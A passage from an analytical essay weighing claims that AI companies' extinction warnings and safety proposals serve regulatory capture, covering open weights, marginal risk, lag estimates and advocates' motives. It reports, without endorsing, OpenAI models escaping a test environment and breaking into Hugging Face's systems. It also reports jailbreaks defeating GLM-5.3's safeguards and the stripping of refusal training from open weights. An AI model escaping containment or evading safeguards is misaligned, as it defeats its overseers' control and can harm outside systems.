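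Amodei's position can reasonably be defended, because a company can correct its own policy in a week if a test turns out to be useless, while a bad law may last for years. He also objected only to laws that were too prescriptive, and Anthropic backed SB 53, the California transparency law, a year later. But people can always improve a test, so his argument could postpone legislation forever unless Anthropic says how good the tests would have to be. Yew and Judge's case shows that safety research can serve as an argument against regulation, which is the reverse of what LeCun and Andreessen feared. Yew and Judge do not claim that the tests are worthless or that the companies are insincere.

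### Does talk of extinction distract people?

The complaint about distraction spread well beyond AI Now. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea on the public. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Except for a control group that read nothing, each participant read five news headlines with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity, about its present harms, or about its benefits. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter, though not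 every experiment included all three questions.

The headlines about extinction made people more worried about it, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Concern about present harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses, did not consistently fall, and in the first experiment it rose slightly. In every group of the third experiment, people considered AI more capable of causing present harms than catastrophes, and more likely to do so.

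One result did look like distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference just missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested. The third experiment, with 4,800 participants, found no such effect.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, took the study to show that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". Hoes said more cautiously in the University of Zurich's announcement that talk of long-term risks was "not automatically" coming at the expense of present ones. Five headlines also can't reproduce the effect of several years of news coverage.

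The critics' better answer is that they were mostly talking about governments. A survey participant can give two dangers a high score without having to choose between them, whereas a legislature has limited hearings, staff and days in session. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open whether they tell us anything about funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

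AI Now makes the claim about governments in *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*, another chapter of its 2025 report. AI Now writes that extinction risk became a central concern in 2023 and often "eclipsed" the harms companies were already causing. Most of the safety work that followed was voluntary and led by industry. British and American officials, for instance, set up institutes that tested models in partnership with the companies.

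The same chapter contains evidence against this, as some politicians addressed both extinction risk and present harms. Vice President Kamala Harris insisted on action against present harms as well in a speech during the Bletchley summit. AI Now also praises Biden's executive order, which he signed at the height of the extinction debate, for its controls on how the government buys and uses AI. Britain's House of Lords also called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

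Later events also fit the critics' argument poorly. If concern about extinction had been crowding out present harms, those harms should have received more attention under the second Trump administration, since Trump calls talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX". AI Now instead describes an attack on regulation of every kind. Too much changed at once for this to be a clean test, but opposition from industry and its political allies explains the lack of laws on present harms at least as well as distraction does. A count of hearings, budgets and bills over these years would be better evidence than either side has offered.

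### How the two versions compare

| | Open-source researchers and investors | Critics of corporate power |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbents they have in mind | OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Those companies, plus Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and other giants |
| What they call capture | Licences and thresholds that keep newcomers out | Weak or voluntary rules that industry helped to shape |
| What they want | Freedom to release weights, with any rules aimed at the uses of AI | Privacy law, stronger unions, action against monopolies, and binding rules that also cover open models |

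Both camps object to letting the leading companies design their own regulation. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) called Trump a fool for saying that AI needed no regulation, but also opposed any plan that left the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

Their remedies conflict most directly over exemptions for open models. LeCun's side considers them essential because a volunteer project cannot afford a compliance department. Widder and colleagues fear that Google and Meta would use them to avoid regulation. They also fear that small firms might lose out, because if the maker of a free model is exempt from legal duties, the start-up that adapts it may have to meet them all.

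The two camps also blame Anthropic for opposite things. In his October 2025 post, Sacks called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy", as Lee (2025) reported in *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*. Four months earlier, the AI Now Institute had complained that Anthropic first opposed SB 1047 and then gave it only hedged support, and that Governor Newsom vetoed the bill under industry pressure.

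## What the accused companies answer

Hassabis replied to LeCun on 31 October 2023, two days after the accusation, in a CNBC interview carried by NBC Chicago (*Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over ‘fearmongering' claim*). He denied that his company was trying to achieve regulatory capture and said he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments. He worried about present harms such as deepfakes and bias, about people misusing general-purpose AI, and about future systems that nobody could control. He wanted to discuss rules early, not "on the eve of some of these dangerous things happening".

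This was a reason to regulate, but it didn't answer LeCun's forecast that the rules would put a few companies in charge of AI. Hassabis came closest to discussing open models when he called misuse a question of "proliferation" and access.

By July 2026, Demis Hassabis had a plan that explicitly covered open models. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that he wanted an industry-funded body, answerable to the US government, to test the most advanced models before release, whether open or closed. Companies would take part voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Independent members would make up most of the board, and open-source developers would have seats. Hassabis said future closed models would be dangerous too.

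### Amodei's replies

In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) replied to critics of Anthropic's support for SB 53, the California transparency law. He pointed out that the law exempts any company with annual revenue below $500 million. Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that tens of thousands of start-ups were Anthropic's customers, so damaging them "makes no sense for us".

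The exemption is the better of these two replies. A start-up that builds an app on Anthropic's model Claude is a customer, but Anthropic would gain if a competing start-up that gives away an equally good model disappeared.

The argument moved to open weights in July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, a cheap model that performed nearly as well as the best American ones. Moonshot planned to release the model's weights, and US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models. Anthropic did not sign an industry letter defending open weights, and critics including Sacks accused it of using safety to protect its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.

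On 27 July, in a post published by Anthropic, Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated such a ban. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". A ban would protect American AI companies from competition, he conceded, but would do nothing about criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. He asked for three other measures:

1. The United States should stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and crack down on smuggling.
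2. It should act against industrial-scale distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Distillation is much cheaper than training from scratch.
3. Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should go through mandatory safety testing before release.

Amodei's greatest fear was that an authoritarian government would use AI to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. He argued that open weights made no difference to this danger, since the most dangerous model might be one a Chinese company trained secretly for the army. Measures 1 and 2 mainly address that fear, and Measure 3 addresses cyberattacks, biological attacks and models that pursue goals their makers did not intend.

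Measures 1 and 2 would also help Anthropic commercially. Chinese companies make many of the strongest open-weight models, and Amodei wrote that distillation can bring China's best models to within a few months of America's. Denying Chinese companies chips and distillation would slow some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors without any ban on open weights. His denial is therefore accurate about bans but doesn't remove the suspicion about motive. The law firm Mishcon de Reya was unimpressed by the complaint about distillation. Its *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) notes that AI companies have themselves been sued for training on allegedly pirated books.

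In August the investor Gavin Baker went further than Sacks. On a podcast Sacks co-hosts, Baker said people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense" (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*).

Amodei answered on X that Silicon Valley libertarians expect regulation to end in capture, while people outside "this bubble" expect it to restrain corporate power. He thought both views were too simple because a rule's effect depends on what it contains. He wrote that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and give smaller competitors an advantage.

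Sacks replied that Amodei wanted "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American driving-licence offices known for their long queues. He said models would wait for approval while China's developers carried on. He also said Amodei considered the most advanced AI "too powerful to distribute", whereas Sacks's side considered it "too powerful to centralize".

The second remark is close to Howard's argument, and Amodei answered it only in part. He accepted that AI tends to concentrate economic power because training and running it takes so much computing. He said open models only partly solve this because they need the same computers, a point Whittaker and her colleagues had made in 2023. Free weights are therefore an incomplete remedy for concentration, but a testing agency could still make concentration worse.

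Baker also blamed Amodei's warnings for turning the public against AI and its data centres. If he was right, the warnings cost the industry money, which weakens Whittaker's claim that they work as advertising. But instead of using this defence, Amodei denied that warnings were the main cause. He said that companies had lost the public's trust and had not yet delivered the benefits they promised.

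### Why nobody can take back a release

The main safety argument for closed weights does not depend on the motives of the people making it:

1. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can withdraw the copies.
2. Anyone with a copy can remove the model's safeguards.
3. Nobody can monitor what people do with the model on their own computers, or cut them off.
4. So if the model has a dangerous capability, that capability stays available to everyone.
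5. A developer should therefore keep the weights of a dangerous model private. This also protects its income, but the income is a side effect.

Organisations with no model to sell accept most of this. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, makes the same argument in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. It concludes that releasing a dangerous model's weights creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also accepts the first three steps. Both reports also describe benefits of open weights. A hospital or a law firm can run an open model without sending its data to anyone, and researchers can study the model's insides.

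The developer of a closed model can screen requests with separate programs, watch for suspicious patterns and ban accounts. These safeguards all depend on controlling access, so they stop working once the weights are released. The developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but AISI says people who have the weights can often reverse this training easily.

A developer could instead leave the dangerous knowledge out of the model. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Moonshot cut hacking data before releasing the model's weights. The model was still about as good at attacking three new simulated networks as Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's strongest closed models of June 2026, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026). Skill at attacking software overlaps heavily with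 skill at writing it, so a developer may struggle to remove one and keep the other. Biological knowledge might be easier to separate. Amodei pointed to research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in modules as one promising approach.

Step 5 is weaker than the others. It covers only dangerous models, so a company that accepts it has no safety reason to withhold the weights of a model that testing has shown to be harmless. It also does not cover methods or test results.

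Closed weights do not make a model safe, either. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with some safeguards reduced when the models escaped from the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Mishcon de Reya notes that OpenAI took around ten days to identify the problem, and that the commercial models available to Hugging Face's defenders had restrictions on the abilities they needed. The defenders used GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

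Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded that open systems able to stop one attack could stop millions more. Papadatos, also interviewed for the article, called that overstated, because a criminal gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. The incident shows that restrictions on closed models can hurt defenders, but not that defenders gain more from open weights than attackers do.

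### How much danger a release adds

Releasing a model that can do harm may add little danger if criminals already have something as good. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues call this added danger "marginal risk" in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), which presents a method for measuring it against closed models and existing tools, such as a search engine.

An analyst using their framework first names a particular threat, since "misuse" is too vague to measure. The analyst then asks how large that threat would be without open models and how well existing defences deal with it. The analyst needs those answers before looking for evidence that open models make the threat worse and asking how hard it would be to strengthen the defences. Finally, the analyst states the assumptions and uncertainties. By this standard, a study showing that an open model can describe a dangerous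 virus proves little unless the researchers also checked what a person could find online.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that there was too little research at the time to establish the marginal risk of open models for most kinds of misuse. They did find clear added harm from open image models, which people were using to make sexual images of others without their consent.

The US government reached a similar view that July. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) study that Biden's executive order had called for, found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions later. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew. This was a setback for anyone who wanted immediate limits on open models, but the study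 concerned the models of 2024.

The framework also has a weakness, because its result depends on which model is used for comparison. A capable open model adds a lot of danger compared with an equally capable closed model whose maker watches for misuse, but almost nothing compared with a similar open model that came out last month. If analysts always used the second comparison, every release could pass while total danger kept rising.

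In September 2026, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, a new Chinese open-weight model, had strong hacking abilities, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards at least 64% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude with its safeguards on. Anthropic profits if customers distrust open models, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) had found similar problems in GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2. It reported that the model's safeguards allowed help with developing attacks, and that people running the model themselves could get around them, however strong they were.

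These tests measure what a model can do, but marginal risk also depends on what people do with it. Nathan Lambert, who advocates open models, tried to check the latter. In early October he had written that GLM-5.3's weights had been public for over a month with little visible effect. He had also written that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability, had become public in April. People called the rush of critical software flaws that followed "Black October".

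In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it. He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for the expensive changes the software industry would have to make. He thought the word suited people who, like him, had expected a difficult period, but understated the trouble for everyone else. He still distinguished extra work for technology companies from public infrastructure going down, though he thought the line between them was thin. A rise in disclosed flaws is ambiguous evidence, since defenders also raise the number when they find and fix flaws. The alarm therefore had some basis, but by the end of October the harm had not reached the "actual disaster" that one prominent podcaster had predicted if Mythos fell into the wrong hands.

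### How long closed weights delay the danger

If open models soon match closed ones, keeping a model closed only delays the spread of its abilities. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the newest general estimate of this delay, Raschka (2026) took the best open model's score on a combined index of tests and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached it. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The true delay would be longer if companies had reached the same scores earlier with models they kept to themselves, as they may have.

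Other estimates range from three to eight months. The research group Epoch AI lists several of its own in *Open-weight models*, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, 2026) gives the group's latest figure for hacking ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that open and closed models can complete. The longest estimate is CAISI's for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, reported in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

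| Source | Date | Ability measured | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 |
| Digital Watch | April 2026 (test) | General | About 8 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General | About 6 |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks | About 4.4 |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |
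| Raschka | December 2026 | General | About 3 |

The safety argument depends on how far open models trail closed ones in dangerous abilities, which may differ from how far they trail in general ability. Kimi K3's general performance alarmed Silicon Valley, but a joint British and American test, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), placed it significantly below the best closed models at hacking. CAISI found the opposite pattern in GLM-5.2, which was about four months behind at hacking and six months behind overall. AISI's estimate of the hacking gap was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and then narrowed, and its December results suggest that the gap has stayed about the same since July.

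A gap of a few months between closed and open models can be useful. AISI describes it as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare. Fasano and colleagues say that the organisations Anthropic gave early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before comparable open models arrived. But finding a flaw protects people only after someone fixes it and users install the fix. Epoch AI reported in October that an open model could turn published security fixes into working attacks before users received the update.

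In biology the same delay might help very little. Amodei warned that a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while preparing a defence would take years even in the best case. If open models follow closed ones within a few months, Anthropic can't solve that problem by keeping its own weights private. Every other developer would also have to hold back, including those in China, and Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global. The safety argument for a company keeping its own weights closed therefore becomes an argument for a rule that binds its competitors, and LeCun's accusation starts from that point.

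The short delay also gives the companies a commercial reason to worry, because customers willing to wait could save more than half. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and an estimated $6.12 for GLM-5.2, which came out four months later.

### Who could afford the tests

Mishcon de Reya considers Amodei's position defensible in principle but says a rich company can absorb the cost of mandatory testing more easily than a small open-source team. Amodei answers by proposing to exempt less capable models entirely, including those from start-ups and universities. OpenAI took a similar position in 2023. Mishcon de Reya calls the exemption "the right structure" but adds that AI companies should not set the thresholds alone.

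The exemption resolves much of the objection. Most open models that are only months behind the leading models come from large or well-funded developers, such as Amazon and Moonshot, which can pay for tests. Governments could also do the testing, as AISI and CAISI already do for some open models.

Failing a test would still hurt an open developer more. A company with a closed model can add filters, limit who uses it and try again. A developer that wants to publish weights has to change the model itself, and may not know how. The same test could therefore keep more open models than closed ones off the market. If steps 1 to 4 of the safety argument are right, this unequal result is justified for models that really are dangerous. But it also means a badly designed test would do the most damage to open developers.

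The kind of exemption matters too. SB 53's revenue limit suits a law about publishing safety plans, but it would suit mandatory testing badly, because a dangerous model does the same harm whether its maker earns $5 million or $5 billion. A limit based on capability avoids this problem, but small developers will eventually cross it as training gets cheaper unless officials raise it. If they raise it to keep pace with the leading companies, exempt models will eventually have the abilities that count as dangerous today.

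## What safety advocates outside the companies answer

Many of the people who warn about extinction don't have an AI company, and the charge implies that they are either dupes or accomplices of those who do. In a post to Ng that DailyAI reproduces, Hinton offered his departure from Google as a "data point" that did not fit the theory of "a big-tech conspiracy". Other advocates point out that the worry is older than the industry, that most technology bosses dismiss it, and that some of their proposed remedies would ruin the leading AI companies.

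### Witnesses with no company to protect

Hinton has since played down speaking freely as his reason for leaving Google. In a June 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), he said he left mainly because he was 75 and wanted to retire, and chose the timing so that he could speak freely at a conference at MIT. A month later, in One Decision's *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025), he called the story of the honest scientist who had to quit to tell the truth "a myth". Google had invited him to stay, work on safety and say what he liked.

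Hinton declined because he expected to censor himself about the dangers. "You can't take their money and then not be influenced," he told One Decision. He thinks many people in the big companies play down the dangers in public. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, made the same complaint. In a post quoted in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that the fear inside the companies was "not a marketing stunt" and that executives softened their language for the press. If Hinton and Coxon are right, working for an AI company makes people understate the danger, which is the opposite of the bias critics allege.

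Fortune (2023) noted that Bengio was the only one of the three Turing Award winners who had not taken a job with a technology giant. Russell has blamed the big technology companies for the lack of rules, saying in September 2023 that governments had been "lulled into inactivity" by decades of hearing that regulation stifles innovation, Fortune (2023) reported.

The worry is also common among researchers who are not famous. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 people who had presented papers at large AI conferences, mostly academics with no company affiliation. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Bengio has cited an earlier survey in which the median answer was 5%. Alexander also lists people who gave up money to issue warnings. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024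 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

Alexander goes too far when he concludes that the stories about a corporate plot are "clearly false". He writes that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton had worked at Google for ten years. More importantly, Ng had accused companies of creating fear, although Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) notes that he named nobody. A company can exaggerate a danger that other people honestly fear, so Hinton's independence refutes the claim that the companies invented the danger but leaves open whether they exaggerated it.

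### A worry older than the industry

Tegmark set off the October 2023 quarrel with a post asking LeCun for "arguments rather than acronyms". He listed people whose arguments needed an answer, starting with Alan Turing.

Warnings about losing control of AI began decades before there was a chatbot market, so the people who gave them were not trying to protect a share of it. Turing said in a 1951 lecture that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. His wartime colleague I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any human could design still cleverer ones, and would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. By 2001, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, was writing about how to make such a machine friendly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom included badly designed superintelligence in a 2002 paper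 on threats to humanity's survival, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the subject to a much larger audience. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and released ChatGPT in November 2022.

Some of the accused executives also worried about AI early on. Alexander links to the 62-page record of an October 2013 discussion between Amodei, Yudkowsky and others about how to prevent a superintelligence from destroying humanity. Amodei was not working in technology at the time, so the record is good evidence against the harshest form of the charge, that he invented a fear to sell a product.

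Altman's record is more mixed. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI launched, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. But in June, while he was helping to set up OpenAI, he said that AI would most likely end the world and that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies".

Knowing who thought of the idea that AI could cause extinction doesn't establish who made it famous, because an idea can sit in philosophy journals for decades until somebody with money and press officers takes it up. Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an article for Prospect from autumn 2026, calls extinction a story "imposed by the AI industry itself".

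Hinton's account of how he changed his mind suggests another explanation. He admits that other people saw the danger 20 years before he did, when neural networks were so primitive that the idea seemed silly to him. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he told the podcaster Steven Bartlett that ChatGPT and a Google system that could explain why a joke was funny had a big effect on him. He had long treated explaining jokes as a test of real understanding. He, at least, changed his mind because of what the models could do, so Ball's claim needs evidence that company publicity persuaded many others.

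### Most technology bosses dismiss the danger

In December 2024 the journalist Garrison Lovely collected what the heads of the most valuable technology companies had said about the danger of extinction from AI, and found that most of them dismissed it or avoided the subject. If fear of extinction helped these companies, one would expect their leaders to spread it.

| Company | Speaker | Position |
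|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Satya Nadella, 2023 | "Not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving, or arriving fast |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, 2016 | Fear of an AI takeover is "more hysterical" than valid |
| Amazon | Jeff Bezos, 2018 | The idea of an AI overlord is "overhyped" |
| Nvidia | Jensen Huang, 2023 | AI is "no different than how microwaves work" |
| Apple | Tim Cook, 2023 | Called for regulation but did not answer the question about extinction |
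| Google | Sundar Pichai, 2023 | Humanity might at some point lose control of the technology |

Elon Musk was the only current head of a tech giant who explicitly called AI an existential risk. Bill Gates had signed the 2023 extinction statement, but he no longer held a formal role at Microsoft.

Lovely also retells a story from Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*. In 2014 Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting to ask him to tone down his warnings, and brought Facebook researchers, including LeCun, to back him up. Metz writes that Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think companies like Facebook would do the world harm. So at least one technology executive expected talk of extinction to hurt his company.

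LeCun can easily answer this point, because he accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, not Nadella or Huang. All three had signed the extinction statement. Commercial interest can also explain why the others were calm. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who trains models and would lose sales if training were limited, while Meta was giving its models away.

Lovely's pattern does more damage to the version that Whittaker and AI Now put forward, since their incumbents include Microsoft and Amazon. If warnings of extinction are good advertising, Nadella and Huang were turning down free publicity. Microsoft was also OpenAI's main backer, and Amazon had invested billions in Anthropic. Both stood to gain from a moat around their partners, yet their chief executives did not repeat the warnings. (Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, did sign the statement.)

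By November 2023 Altman was saying he didn't think we were all going to go extinct, and his September 2024 essay on the future of AI did not mention extinction. A cynic would say he used the fear of extinction while it attracted money and staff and dropped it once it attracted regulators, but he may instead have changed his mind.

The warnings have become stronger since Lovely wrote. *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* (Legum, 2026) describes a September essay in which Amodei called for slower development because AI models might be able to take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. Musk then said that people should believe the companies when they call their own models very dangerous. Legum called Amodei's proposals "relatively toothless" and found no substantive sign that Anthropic was holding back its own models.

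### Halts, rules and closed weights

The March 2023 letter from Tegmark's Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Bengio signed it, and *A.I. pioneer Yoshua Bengio says Big Tech’s arms race threatens* (Bove, 2023) reports that two months later he called the companies' competition "unhealthy". Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for too little. In Time, the same month as the letter, he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published a book urging an international treaty to enforce such a halt.

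OpenAI and Anthropic depend on training new models and selling access to them. An enforced halt would leave them with ageing products and enormous bills for computing power, so a lobbyist for either company would be unlikely to ask for one. Andreessen's comparison with Prohibition also doesn't fit a halt, because bootleggers could hide a still and keep selling, whereas a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city is hard to hide.

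The call for a six-month pause is weaker evidence, because a pause would have helped companies that were behind. Musk signed the letter and announced his own AI company that July. Still, the pause would have benefited OpenAI's challengers, not OpenAI.

The best reply is that a demand does a company no harm if no government grants it. Legislators who have heard Yudkowsky ask for a halt may find licensing moderate by comparison, and an incumbent could tolerate licensing. The demand for a halt is therefore good evidence of the motives of the people making it, but much weaker evidence of what laws may result.

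Many safety advocates do not want a general halt. Hinton told One Decision that there was no chance of stopping AI because it has too many good uses. He wants strong regulation and a public that pushes politicians as hard as the technology companies do. In October 2023, he and Bengio joined 22 other experts in proposing that companies and governments spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety, VentureBeat reported. Russell asked the US Senate that year for basic safety requirements, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023). By February 2026, Russell believed that the company heads wanted to disarm but could not do so "unilaterally" because their investors would throw them out (Fortune, 2026).

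These positions overlap. Hinton, Bengio and Russell all signed an October 2025 statement, also from Tegmark's institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Such a ban would let companies keep selling today's products but stop the leading ones from pursuing their goal of superintelligence.

Keeping weights closed is the remedy that suits the incumbents best, since they already do it. Hinton supports it bluntly, writing during the argument with LeCun, "Let's open source nuclear weapons too to make them safer." If an advocate asked only for closed weights, rivals that release theirs would have to change, while OpenAI could continue as before.

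In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, published in July 2024, Bengio wrote that releasing the models of the time might well do more good than harm, because it let academics study them. He worried about later models, and thought elected governments rather than company chief executives should decide which ones were too dangerous to release, which would take the decision away from both Altman and Zuckerberg.

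Bengio shares LeCun's fear of concentrated power. In his talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he lists power-sharing as a benefit of open weights, and in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* he complained that the use of AI to create or preserve monopolies gets too little attention. But he expects rising costs to leave only a few organisations able to train the most advanced systems, whether or not anyone publishes weights. He would therefore force those organisations to include outsiders, such as independent scientists and civil society groups, in their governance, and to give trusted researchers supervised access to their code. LeCun could fairly answer that including outsiders in governance would not give customers more companies to choose from.

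### What an interested witness is worth

Both sides argue at length about motives. A speaker's motive changes how much a listener should learn from hearing a claim, though it cannot make the claim false. A little arithmetic with invented numbers shows the size of the effect.

Suppose a listener initially sees a 20% chance that the danger is serious. In 100 such cases, the danger would be serious in 20. A disinterested expert warns 90% of the time when the danger is serious and 10% of the time when it is not. That expert would warn in 18 of the 20 dangerous cases and 8 of the 80 safe ones. The danger is serious in 18 of those 26 cases, so a warning should raise the listener's estimate from 20% to about 69%.

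A company that profits from warnings gives false alarms more often. If it warns 60% of the time when there is no serious danger, it gives 48 false alarms in 80 safe cases. If it also gives 18 correct warnings, only 18 of its 66 warnings are correct, so a listener who hears one should put the chance of serious danger at about 27%.

| Who warns | Chance of warning if the danger is serious | Chance of warning if it is not | Listener's estimate afterwards |
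|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested expert | 0.9 | 0.1 | 69% |
| Company that profits from warning | 0.9 | 0.6 | 27% |
| Company that would warn either way | 0.9 | 0.9 | 20% |

A warning from even the least trustworthy company leaves the listener's estimate at 20%, where it started, so the warning is not evidence that AI is safe. People who reason that the danger must be imaginary because Amodei profits from his warnings are mistaken.

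Most of the argument about motives is about the 0.6, the chance that a company with nothing to worry about would issue a warning. That chance might be higher if warnings bring in customers and friendly laws, but it would be low if they frighten the public and attract regulators, as Zuckerberg seems to have feared in 2014. At 0.3, the same warning would bring the listener's estimate to 43%.

The same discount applies to people who say there is no danger. If a disinterested expert would give reassurance with probability 0.9 in a safe world and 0.1 in a dangerous one, hearing it should lower a listener's estimate of the probability of danger from 20% to about 3%. A company that profits from openness might give reassurance with probability 0.9 in a safe world and 0.6 in a dangerous one, which should lower the estimate only to about 14%.

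LeCun has moved towards the second case. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) interviewed him in October about the dangers and his plans for AMI Labs, which Alexander calls a $3 billion company. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) argues that industry insiders and political groups, with motives of their own, did much to spread the attacks on safety advocates that followed Coxon's resignation. He concedes that well-funded groups also promote the advocates' warnings.

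The number of experts who agree is also weaker evidence than it looks. If a second disinterested expert reaches the same view independently, a listener's confidence should rise from 69% to about 95%, but it should stay at 69% if the second expert merely trusts the first. Hinton and Bengio are old friends and collaborators, and many advocates have read the same few books, so a hundred signatures are far weaker evidence than a hundred separate investigations. Shared funders and employers would weaken that evidence further.

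Testimony matters less when a listener can check the argument. Bengio's central claim is that nobody yet knows how to make a smarter-than-human system behave as its developers intend. A critic can refute that by producing a method that works, without knowing anything about Bengio's income.

### Sincere people can still help a company

None of this refutes LeCun's milder accusation that Hinton and Bengio were helping the companies without meaning to. According to VentureBeat, he wrote that lying was "a big word that I haven't used" and that some technology leaders were "genuinely worried", though he thought they were mistaken.

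A lobbyist can quote Hinton and Turing in support of a rule against open models, even if Hinton left Google for unselfish reasons and Turing had the same worry in 1951. The lobbyist can also repeat Yudkowsky's warning without mentioning that he wants to close the companies down. Whittaker similarly wrote that Big Tech was "leveraging" an ideology for its own ends. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues that fear of superintelligence is driving decisions that make AI less transparent and more concentrated.

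Bengio answers that the companies have mostly used their influence against regulation. In his 2024 essay he wrote that the technology lobby had blocked or watered down laws in many countries, and that opponents of regulation often had a financial interest in going faster. Marcus, who agrees with LeCun about what today's models understand, likewise wanted strict European rules so that big technology companies would not "run the world". LeCun thinks the companies found the scientists' warnings useful, whereas on Bengio and Marcus's account they found them a nuisance. The companies' lobbying records are better evidence on this than anything Hinton or Bengio can say about their own motives.

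## Whether the secrecy was for safety or for competition

OpenAI and Anthropic have left a long record of their reasons for secrecy. They wrote some of it for the public or investors, while other parts stayed private until a lawsuit made them public. The private documents deserve more weight because people writing to colleagues have less reason to make themselves look good.

### The plan to become less open

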